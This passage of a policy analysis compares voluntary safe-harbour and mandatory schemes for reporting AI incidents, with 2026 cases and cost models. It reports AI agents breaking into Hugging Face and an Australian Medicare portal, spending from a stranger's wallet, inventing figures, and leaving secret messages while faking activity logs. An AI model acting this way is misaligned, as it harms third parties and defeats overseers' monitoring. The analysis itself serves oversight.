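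The annual totals are easy to misread. Reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, but the pandemic had grounded much of the fleet, so the fall doesn't show that flying became safer. When the numbers recovered in 2023, NASA called this a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. That may be right, but there were also more flights to report on. An AI regulator would need to know how many hours agents had run to interpret a change in the number of reports.

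The aviation reports are much better for finding hazards, since a single report can be enough. NASA had sent out 7,436 safety alerts by the end of 2023, about one for every 280 reports. After one alert, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X that marked pavement closed to aircraft, because pilots might not see it in bad weather. The airport could act without knowing how many pilots had been confused. Similarly, one report of a test network with an open connection could lead every developer to check its own.

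In 2009 the Transportation Department's inspector general audited the Aviation Safety Action Program, in which airline employees report to a joint committee. The audit found that the FAA had not worked out how to compile and analyse the reports nationally, so it was missing trends that no single airline could see. In 2010 the Government Accountability Office found that smaller airlines were less likely to take part in the FAA's voluntary programmes.

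### What companies disclosed to EPA

Data from environmental law show how much the violations companies disclose voluntarily can differ from those a regulator finds itself. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) used case files from 1994 to 1999 to compare about 3,400 violations disclosed under EPA's Audit Policy with those EPA found through ordinary enforcement.

| | Disclosed under the Audit Policy | Found by ordinary enforcement |
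|---|---|---|
| Failures to report or keep records | 91.5% | 17% |
| Everything else, including pollution | 8.5% | 83% |
| Average fine per violation, before any reduction | $5,674 | $17,800 in administrative cases, $527,236 in civil court |

In 1998 EPA publicised 600 disclosed violations at 314 sites. Of these, 511 were failures by the telephone company GTE to tell the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid.

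The comparison has limits. EPA's own cases are not a random sample, because its inspectors look for violations they consider important. The Audit Policy also excludes violations that caused serious harm, so part of the difference is deliberate. And companies may have found and fixed many serious violations without telling EPA, in which case the data would not include them. These limits are unlikely to explain all of such a large gap. Fines were also lower for disclosed violations under nearly every individual law.

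*Corporate self policing and the environment* compared 551 companies that disclosed violations with 551 other violators between 1998 and 2000, and found a similar pattern. Large companies were more likely to use the policy, and companies tended to use it for paperwork violations. Unlike Stafford, the study found no evidence that inspections and enforcement led to more disclosure.

Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest that the structure of the fine may explain part of the skew, since EPA waives the punitive part but still collects what the company saved by not complying. Leaving lawsuits aside, a company gains from disclosure only if the punitive share of the total fine is larger than its chance of escaping detection. With a 0.3 chance of discovery, the punitive share has to exceed 70%. In GTE's case it was 98%, because the company had saved only $52,264 by not reporting its batteries and EPA waived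 $2.38 million. A factory that had saved a large sum by not treating its waste would have gained much less from disclosure.

This is awkward for an AI regulator, because recovering a developer's savings is one of the better ways to keep it careful. In the hacking example, the developer saved $150,000 by skipping the network check. That is 13% of the combined $1.15 million, so having to repay it would do little to discourage a report. But if a developer had saved $5 million by running a year of tests without monitoring them, the savings would be 83% of the total, and it would have far more reason to keep quiet. The regulator would hear about mistakes that saved developers little and miss the shortcuts that saved them a lot. It could let self-reporters keep part of a very large saving, which would weaken prevention somewhat, or inspect for such shortcuts itself.

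Lawsuits may have had a similar effect. Pfaff and Sanchirico note that a paperwork violation that a company has corrected and disclosed generally can't support a private suit, whereas illegal pollution is more likely to. Similarly, an AI developer is more likely to be sued over an intrusion with a victim than over a near miss, which is an argument for extending a use restriction to the serious cases.

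### How an exemption hid device failures

Regulatory relief can also make an existing public record less complete. American makers of medical devices must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, which publishes the reports in a searchable database. From the late 1990s, the FDA exempted some makers from filing individual reports about well-known problems and let them send periodic summaries instead. The summaries did not go into the public database.

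In 2019 the journalist Christina Jewett revealed in Kaiser Health News that makers had reported at least 1.1 million incidents this way since 2016. The public database held 84 reports of surgical stapler injuries or malfunctions for 2016, while the FDA had received nearly 10,000 stapler malfunction reports through the summaries. A surgeon who checked the database would have seen less than 1% of the reports. The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and published the old reports.

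The exemption had a reasonable purpose, since further reports of a familiar fault add little to the understanding of it. An AI regulator might also want developers to bundle repeated incidents. But it should publish the number of incidents in each bundle, because a hospital or bank choosing between two models needs to know how often each one fails.

### The AI incidents of 2026

OpenAI's disclosures are the largest recent set of incident reports from a single developer. By 16 October 2026, the company had published 19 cases on a page it set up after the Hugging Face break-in (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). Most of the incidents happened in May or June, and OpenAI took months to discover or disclose them. In one, a model spent money from somebody else's cryptocurrency wallet after reasoning that the owner had effectively abandoned it.

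The 19 cases are only some of those OpenAI has investigated, according to Playtech's *OpenAI publică noi incidente cu AI care a încercat să ocolească regulile*. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) reports that the company gives priority to new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour, and findings that challenge assumptions about safety. These are sensible criteria for choosing cases that other researchers can learn from. But if a fault occurred 500 times, OpenAI might publish only the first instance, and readers couldn't tell whether the fault was common or rare.

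A similar judgement had already kept one large episode from the public. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, said it had considered the episode similar to examples it had already shared.

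Incidents with victims may also be published later than others. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that OpenAI puts cases affecting a third party on what it calls a "Slow Track". On 16 September, six days after emailing Australia about the Medicare statistics portal, OpenAI published six reports from faster tracks, which did not include the Medicare break-in. Waiting makes sense because announcing a flaw before the victim has fixed it would help attackers, but anyone who analysed the September reports would have missed an intrusion into a government system.

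The time between an incident and its discovery varied widely. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates for the Australian case from documents tabled in parliament. Most of the delay was at OpenAI, but some was within government. The agent entered the portal early on 19 June, and OpenAI had recorded the intrusion by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. It emailed the responsible agency on 10 September. Staff there saw the email the next day and confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after the email was sent.

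The sources disagree about how and when OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* dates the break-in to 11–13 July and says that OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July and informed Hugging Face the next day. Martin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour*, wrote that OpenAI learned of the hack from Hugging Face weeks later. A delay of weeks is inconsistent with OpenAI's dates. Hugging Face may have discovered the break-in before OpenAI discovered its source, but that would not explain the difference in timing.

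The table puts these cases beside several others. The discovery dates for OpenAI's September reports come from Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*.

| Incident | Who found it | From event to discovery | From discovery to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models enter three organisations | Anthropic, in old logs | Up to about three months | Published within the month |
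| OpenAI's agents enter Hugging Face | Disputed | 6 to 8 days, by OpenAI's account | 1 day to tell the victim |
| OpenAI's agent enters the Medicare portal | OpenAI, in old logs | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days to tell the victim |
| OpenAI's model spends from a stranger's wallet | OpenAI | More than two months | Up to about six weeks to publish |
| OpenAI's model uses an exposed access key, then invents figures | OpenAI | Unclear | 114 days to publish |
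| OpenAI's model contacts an outside chatbot during training | OpenAI's automated monitor | About 15 minutes | Less than four weeks to publish |

The 15-minute discovery dates from 20 September, after the summer's break-ins. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all its reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic, according to Forlini. It should therefore notice more incidents, and sooner, so the number of reports it makes could rise even if its models were behaving better.

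Developers found most of the incidents in the table themselves. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* credits developers, independent researchers, breached companies and government evaluators with bringing the recent incidents to light. But the companies that Anthropic contacted had not noticed the intrusions. An outsiders' list of such quiet intrusions would be short, so any estimate based on its overlap with the developers' list would be very uncertain.

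### Who takes part and who stays out

Some developers may be missing from the data altogether, because testing is voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic let CAISSI test their models, but no developer has to. CAISSI can test models with downloadable weights without the developer's cooperation. In 2025, under its former name, it evaluated such models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A regulator can therefore get evaluation data on these models without offering anything in return.

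Enforcement relief that covers only developers would miss most incidents involving open-weight models. A company that releases a model's weights doesn't see what happens when somebody else runs the model, and the logs belong to whoever ran it, so the company couldn't report most incidents even if it wanted to. Suppose that closed models cause 60 incidents a year, of which developers report half, and open-weight models cause 40, of which nobody reports any. The regulator would receive 30 reports, all about closed models, and might conclude that open-weight models were safer.

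The Frontier Model Forum runs a scheme through which large developers share information about flaws in AI systems, threats such as unauthorised access to models, and dangerous capabilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed its agreement. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found no public evidence that xAI systematically shared such information with other companies. It also found few details of how the Forum's agreement worked in practice.

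Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are subject to Chinese government rules that require them to report unlawful content. An American promise of leniency offers them little, because American regulators could hardly take action against them anyway, and the Chinese government might object to their sending incident reports to those regulators.

The Frontier Model Forum's scheme also does not automatically supply data to a regulator. The Forum treats sharing with government as separate from formal incident reporting, and describes it as potentially informal and "shaped by mutual agreement". A developer can brief officials on whatever it thinks useful. This may help them understand a new threat, but it gives them no basis for counting threats or incidents.

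The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would cover a wider range of organisations. It was proposed by a coalition of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Cloud providers, companies that use AI models, independent researchers and infrastructure operators could all take part, so the exchange might receive reports of incidents with open-weight models that the models' developers never see. Government agencies could attend as observers but would have no control.

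Members would send a confidential report within four business days and a progress report on repairs within 90. They would have to report an intrusion even if the model had treated its surroundings as simulated. This rule is useful for comparing companies, because each developer might otherwise decide for itself whether to count such intrusions.

SAFE offers no safe harbour. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. This may be true of security firms, which have exchanged information about attacks for years and would often be reporting somebody else's failure. A developer would take a much bigger risk by reporting that its own agent had broken into a stranger's server. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presents the scheme as a draft for comment, and its named contributors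 include Hugging Face and Red Hat but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. If the largest developers stayed out, SAFE could miss most incidents during frontier training and testing, even with hundreds of members.

Small developers have a simpler reason to stay out of any scheme. A full incident report might take a few days of an engineer's and a lawyer's time, which is trivial for OpenAI but not for a company of ten people. A short form for minor incidents would help.

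### How long the schemes last

The length of a scheme also limits what a regulator can learn from it.

| Scheme | Planned length | Possible extension | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House task force's recommended relief | 12 months | Perhaps longer | No agency known to have adopted it |
| Utah's agreements under its 2024 law | 12 months | Up to 12 more | Doctronic's announced in January 2026 |
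| SANDBOX Act waivers | 2 years | Four renewals, to 10 years in all | Not enacted |
| Upstart's no-action letter | 3 years | A second letter for 3 more | Ended in 2022, after nearly five years |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act | 10 years | Several short extensions | Due to expire on 11 December |
| FDA's TEMPO pilot | No end date | June 2036 seems to be the limit | Four companies chosen by late August |
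| EPA's Audit Policy | No end date | None needed | Running since 1995 |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | No end date | None needed | Running since the mid-1970s |

Twelve months is long enough to find out whether the reporting form works, how quickly developers notice intrusions, and which faults recur. If several companies report open connections in their test networks, the regulator can warn the others before the year ends.

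A year is too short to reveal much about rare disasters, so 12 months without a reported catastrophic incident would be weak evidence that the systems were safe. Even if the regulator would have heard of every such incident, the true rate could still be as high as about three a year, at 95% confidence. If it hears of only 40% of them, the upper limit rises to 7.5 a year, and if it hears of only 10%, to 30.

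Slow discovery shortens the window further. Suppose ten incidents happen each month and developers report each one three months later. At the end of the year, the regulator has reports on the 90 incidents from the first nine months and none on the 30 that followed. Incidents would seem to stop after September if the regulator sorted them by the date they happened. Conversely, the number of reports may jump at the beginning, when developers clear a backlog of old incidents. The regulator should therefore record when each incident happened, when the developer discovered it and when the developer reported it. It could then leave the most recent months out of any trend until the late reports have arrived.

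Even with good dates, one year of data couldn't show whether relief had made developers more or less careful. The regulator would have no comparable data from the year before, and developers would have replaced many of their models in the meantime. Guerrero and Innes needed 15 years of emissions data, from states with different laws, to detect the effect of immunity on pollution. If several agencies adopt the task force's recommendation, they could learn more by starting at different times or offering different terms.

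### What happens as the end date approaches

The effect of a safe harbour's end date depends on whether reports remain protected afterwards. If they do, developers have a reason to report before that date. A company that knew of three unreported intrusions would report all of them in the last weeks, perhaps before it understood what had caused them. The number of reports would peak and then drop suddenly, and neither change would reflect how the models were behaving.

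If protection might not last, developers will start withholding reports before it ends. In the hacking example, reporting cost $1 million with a use restriction and a full waiver and $6 million with no relief, while silence cost $1.8 million. If the developer sees a chance q that its protection will fail, reporting costs $1 million plus q times $5 million on average. That exceeds $1.8 million once q is above 0.16, so a one in six chance of losing protection is enough to stop the developer from reporting.

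Developers would stop searching for old incidents even sooner. If a log review takes two months, a developer has little reason to start one six weeks before the protection ends, because it might discover an intrusion when reports are no longer protected.

The approaching expiry of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act should in theory encourage companies to share sooner, since reports made before it lapses stay protected, but it also brings doubt and legal fees. Four weeks before the Act was due to expire in September 2026, the law firm alert *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) suggested that companies consult lawyers about what else might protect them if it lapsed, such as the contract terms of a sharing programme. Companies faced the same question again before the December expiry.

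A regulator that wants only a temporary scheme can avoid much of this by tying protection to the date of the incident. It could cover any incident during the 12 months, provided the developer reported it promptly after discovery and no later than, say, a year after the window closed. Developers would have no reason to rush a report in the final week, and they could search the last few months of logs without worrying that they had started too late.

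## Protected voluntary reporting compared with mandatory reporting

Most of the schemes described so far let developers decide whether to report. A legislature can instead require them to report and punish those that don't. California and the European Union have already done so, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 showed that the effect of such a law depends heavily on which incidents it covers.

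### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, or has started to. The company must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Four kinds of event count:

- Somebody gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
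- A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The agent in the hacking example copied some records from one server, so the developer would almost certainly have nothing to report.

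California's SB 53 requires a developer to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's public-records law doesn't apply to incident reports, but officials may pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. SB 53 doesn't stop those bodies from using a report against the developer. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a failure to report, but only from developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller developers have the same duty, but SB 53 sets no penalty if they ignore it.

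New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same four categories. The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they know enough to reasonably believe it has occurred. Delaying a formal conclusion therefore doesn't extend the deadline. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, a new state office will receive the reports and may make rules requiring more information after an incident.

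The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). A voluntary code of practice sets the deadline at two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Companies that sign the code must also send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). These reports must analyse the root cause. The Commission says that filing a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, but the AI Office can still use it to investigate.

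| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Yes | From 1 January 2027 | Yes, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| Trigger | Four kinds of critical safety incident | The same four | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Under the code, 2 days for disrupted infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
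| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests | Exempt from public-records requests | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

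These laws also provide some evaluation data. Under SB 53, a large developer must send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, normally every three months. It must also publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a new model. The EU code calls for independent evaluators to test most new frontier models and recommends giving them at least 20 business days. A regulator that can demand evaluation data doesn't have to offer enforcement relief to get it. But a summary may leave out the test settings and abandoned runs that the regulator would need to compare developers.

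### Europe's cooperative year

The EU's reporting duty began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could fine anyone for breaking it. The Commission promised to cooperate during that year with companies that signed the code, which was a form of enforcement discretion. If a signatory hadn't yet carried out every commitment, the AI Office would assume it was acting in good faith and help it comply.

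Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Kodama and Chen quote Commission guidance that companies outside the code may receive more requests for information, so signing could bring lighter supervision even after the first year.

The arrangement left the duty to report in force, unlike the relief that the White House task force recommended. Signatories got time to build their reporting systems and knew when the leniency would end.

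Just before it ended, a Commission official said the AI Office would maintain a "constructive dialogue" with developers (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Researchers and campaigners had urged the Commission to use its powers early. One of them, Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI, thought the first three to six months would set the tone for years.

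The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring. Others, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data. Such requests come before formal proceedings, but a company can be fined for an incorrect or incomplete answer.

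OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents about their agents' break-ins, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), which relies on Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Supporters of mandates can reasonably cite this as a case where voluntary disclosure fell short and the regulator needed the power to demand more. A company's lawyers may instead conclude that volunteering documents doesn't prevent further investigation.

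The Commission hasn't obviously broken its promise, since it sent the requests after the cooperative year ended. But the break-ins happened during that year. To penalise them, the Commission would have to decide whether "good faith" covered a failure to contain an agent or only a signatory's slowness in adopting the code.

### The Hugging Face breach under each law

At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

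It is less clear whether the incident falls under the fourth category, deception. Independent investigators found that OpenAI's agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The exception for tests designed to provoke deception may not apply, because the agents were taking a hacking test. The state's position is easier to defend on the final requirement, that the deception show a materially greater catastrophic risk. But the wording is vague enough that a cautious company might report an event that a reluctant one would not. New York's RAISE Act has the same wording, so its shorter deadline wouldn't help if the developer decided that the incident didn't count.

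OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the break-in. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, argue that the law required this report but may not require one next time. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before release, and lawyers disagree about how that exclusion applies to agents that escape from a test. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, write that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model. If the exclusion applies, OpenAI might not have to report an escape by the unreleased model alone.

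That would be a serious gap, because developers usually test their most capable models before releasing them or finishing their safeguards. The same exemption could cover the developer in the hacking example if its agent ran on an unreleased model. A law could avoid the problem by making coverage depend on whether an agent reached somebody else's system, whatever the model's release status.

### The case for relief, mandates and a mixture

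Supporters of relief can cite SB 53 as an example of the problems with mandatory reporting. A legislature has to define incidents in advance, and it can narrow the definition before the bill passes. According to a California Legislature analysis, lawmakers narrowed some categories to events that caused harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. By the state's own reading, the resulting law did not cover the best-known AI incident of the following year.

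A protected voluntary channel doesn't need as precise a list of reportable events as a mandatory rule does, because a developer can report anything that worries it. Some harmful events are also hard to describe in a statute. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, discuss a hacking campaign in which attackers split the work into innocent-looking tasks for Anthropic's Claude. They argue that it would not clearly have been reportable under the EU's draft guidelines for high-risk AI systems, which assume that one system causes one failure.

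Fear of liability gives a developer another reason to report only what the statute demands. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes a safe harbour from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that developers could pay a deposit when they join and get it back gradually if they participate in good faith. A dishonest developer could then lose money that the regulator already holds.

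Supporters of mandates answer that volunteers report late and choose what outsiders may see. OpenAI let the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face break-in. But it limited them to 18 days of activity starting on 26 June, although it had noticed irregular behaviour in May, according to Mission Local. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards or response had worked. Their report was useful, but it couldn't establish whether managers had ignored earlier warnings. A mandate can also reach companies that would never volunteer.

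The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) wants mandatory reporting to include near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use, which should cover the hacking example. It also wants the law to specify which data developers must preserve, make it easier to trace an agent to whoever is responsible for it, and require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents. Developers would have to plan how to fix the failure, and someone would check that they had fixed it.

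The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require developers to report to the Commerce Department within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that a reportable event had occurred. These events include a model trying to evade oversight or gain unauthorised access to systems, and near misses in which only luck, not the developer's safeguards, prevented serious harm. Developers would also have to report some dangerous abilities, such as giving substantial help to somebody building a biological weapon, so the bill would cover evaluation data as well as incidents. The maximum penalty would be $2 million, and each day of a continuing violation would count as a separate offence.

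But GovAI and Moran both combine compulsion with protection for those who report. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. Moran's bill would protect the mandatory reports themselves. No one could use a report as evidence against the developer, and federal, state and local governments could not use the information in it to bring an enforcement action. Officials could still use that information to respond to a danger or to punish a breach of the reporting duty.

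Another mixed approach makes it mandatory to report serious incidents, while near misses go through a protected voluntary scheme. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) drew on other industries to make an early case for combining mandatory and voluntary reporting. Wei and Heim studied nine safety-critical industries and also considered how mandatory thresholds can work alongside voluntary channels.

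If near misses receive more protection than serious incidents, developers have a reason to report serious incidents as near misses. In the hacking example, an unprotected report costs the developer $6 million, and one with a use restriction and a full penalty waiver costs $1 million. If serious incidents got no protection and near misses got both protections, the developer would save $5 million by calling its intrusion a near miss. A regulator could reduce that saving to $1 million by giving both kinds of report the same use restriction and waiving the penalty only for near misses.

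### Whether the penalty is large enough

Under a mandate, a developer that does not report an incident faces a penalty on top of whatever it would have paid anyway. The table assumes that the intrusion is reportable, the chance of discovery is 0.3, and the authorities impose the maximum penalty. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Rule | Cost of silence | Cost of a report | Developer's choice |
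|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, penalty of 1 | 2.1 | 6 | Silence |
| SB 53 with the original penalty of 10 | 4.8 | 6 | Silence |
| Moran's bill, discovered 30 days after the deadline | 19.8 | 1 | Report |
| EU, developer with 10,000 in turnover | 91.8 | 6 | Report |

California's penalty is too small to change a developer's decision about whether to report, even at the level lawmakers first proposed. The EU's maximum penalty would make reporting worthwhile even if the chance of discovery were only about 2%. Under Moran's bill, a developer that fails to report for 30 days could face $60 million in penalties, and the use restriction makes reporting much cheaper. The table assumes that no agency builds a case against the reporting developer from other evidence.

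Few companies would expect the maximum fine, though. A security executive quoted in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) expected more orders to correct problems than large fines in the first year. The executive also thought an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine. American developers may also hope that politics will restrain the Commission, since President Trump has threatened the EU with "a very big price" over its treatment of American technology companies.

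The size of the penalty matters less if nobody finds the incidents. The evidence on whether they are found is mixed. Victims of Anthropic's models noticed nothing, while outside researchers exposed OpenAI's agents on the German wiki. But a mandate can raise the chance of discovery in ways that an offer of relief can't. Moran's bill would let the Commerce Department demand records and testimony. The AI Office runs an anonymous channel for employees of AI companies, and SB 53 bars retaliation against staff who work on safety risks and report a violation. Once reporting is compulsory, an engineer who knows that their company hid an intrusion has a clear violation to report.

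### Whether protection makes developers careless

A mandate without protection preserves the developer's incentive to prevent intrusions. If a reported intrusion costs $6 million, the network check saves $600,000 on average, four times what it costs. With full protection, the check costs the developer more than it saves. Moran's bill could weaken that incentive, because an agency that knew about an intrusion only from the report could not penalize the developer for it. The emissions data from American states suggest this risk is real, since pollution rose where companies had complete immunity.

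An unprotected mandate can also discourage developers from looking for incidents. SB 53's deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer that never reads its logs owes no report. It still faces a 0.3 chance that somebody else will expose the intrusion, for an expected cost of $1.8 million. If it finds the intrusion and reports it, it pays $6 million without protection or $1 million with full protection. Full protection would therefore make looking worthwhile, as long as the search was cheap enough.

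A legislature can deal with this by requiring developers to monitor their agents and review the logs, as well as report what they find. Without those requirements, a tougher penalty for failing to report may give developers more reason not to look for incidents. Moran's bill could also keep a partial penalty for the intrusion itself, such as the $800,000 in the earlier example, which would make the network check worthwhile again.

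### Full reports or minimal ones

SB 53's reporting form has to cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A developer could comply in a paragraph without explaining why a test network was connected to the internet. The EU code calls for much more, including the chain of events and the corrective measures, but the AI Office's complaint about OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents suggests that getting full answers may take several rounds.

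It's also hard to tell whether the EU's duty brings reports in early. The Commission confirmed in September 2026 that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the German wiki, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). By then, outside researchers had made the episode public. A spokesperson declined to say when the report arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether the law or the publicity prompted OpenAI to file it.

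Mandatory reporting can miss most of the events it covers, as it has in US hospitals. In 2012 the US health department's inspector general estimated that about 12% of harmful events among hospitalised Medicare patients met state reporting requirements, but that hospitals had reported only about 1% of all harmful events. Hospitals had not recorded most of the unreported events in their own incident systems. A duty to report AI incidents would likewise do little if companies didn't first detect and record them.

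The most encouraging evidence comes from Danish aviation. A 2001 law made reporting certain incidents compulsory, but protected people who reported from punishment and kept their identities confidential. Reports from air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Denmark changed several things at once, so the figures can't show how much of the increase came from the duty to report and how much from the protection. The controllers were also individuals with little to fear from lawsuits. Still, the figures are a reason to take seriously the combination of duty and protection in Moran's bill.

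### Who loses a remedy

SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave other legal claims intact. The company whose server the agent entered could still sue for negligence, and a regulator could still act under other laws. But neither law requires the developer to tell the injured company, and the company can't obtain the report through a public-records request. If it never noticed the intrusion, it is unlikely to learn that it has grounds to sue.

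Moran's bill would take more away, because the injured company couldn't use the report in court and a state attorney general couldn't base a case on it. Both could still use evidence they obtained independently, and the company could probably demand the agent's original logs, because the developer didn't create them for the report. But the company would first have to know about the intrusion. The bill requires the Commerce Department to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs of reports, but it doesn't require anyone to inform the victim.

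Congress could also require the developer to notify the victim. Under a voluntary scheme, that duty could easily persuade the developer to stay silent, but a mandate with a large penalty would make silence less attractive. Under Moran's bill, silence would cost $19.8 million, so reporting would still be much less expensive even if notice raised its cost from $1 million back to $5 million. A legislature can therefore give victims more protection under a mandate than under a voluntary scheme.

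### The bills before Congress in December 2026

Congress had not passed Moran's bill by early December, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Other proposals would rely more on inspection and approval. CNA reported in September that one Senate proposal would let the commerce secretary seek evidence that AI companies were taking precautions against harm.

*The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three broader proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models, and let the government block dangerous ones. One is Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act. Another, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. None would override stronger state laws, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act could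 continue alongside them.

None of these powers protects a company that reports. A regulator that can block a release has less need to offer relief for evaluation data, because a developer must satisfy the regulator anyway to sell its model. It is harder to use this power to get data on incidents inside a developer's test network. The third proposal, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might see the logs directly. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This would strengthen the claim of the company in the hacking example. It would also give the developer more reason to check its network, but more reason to hide any intrusion the evaluators missed.
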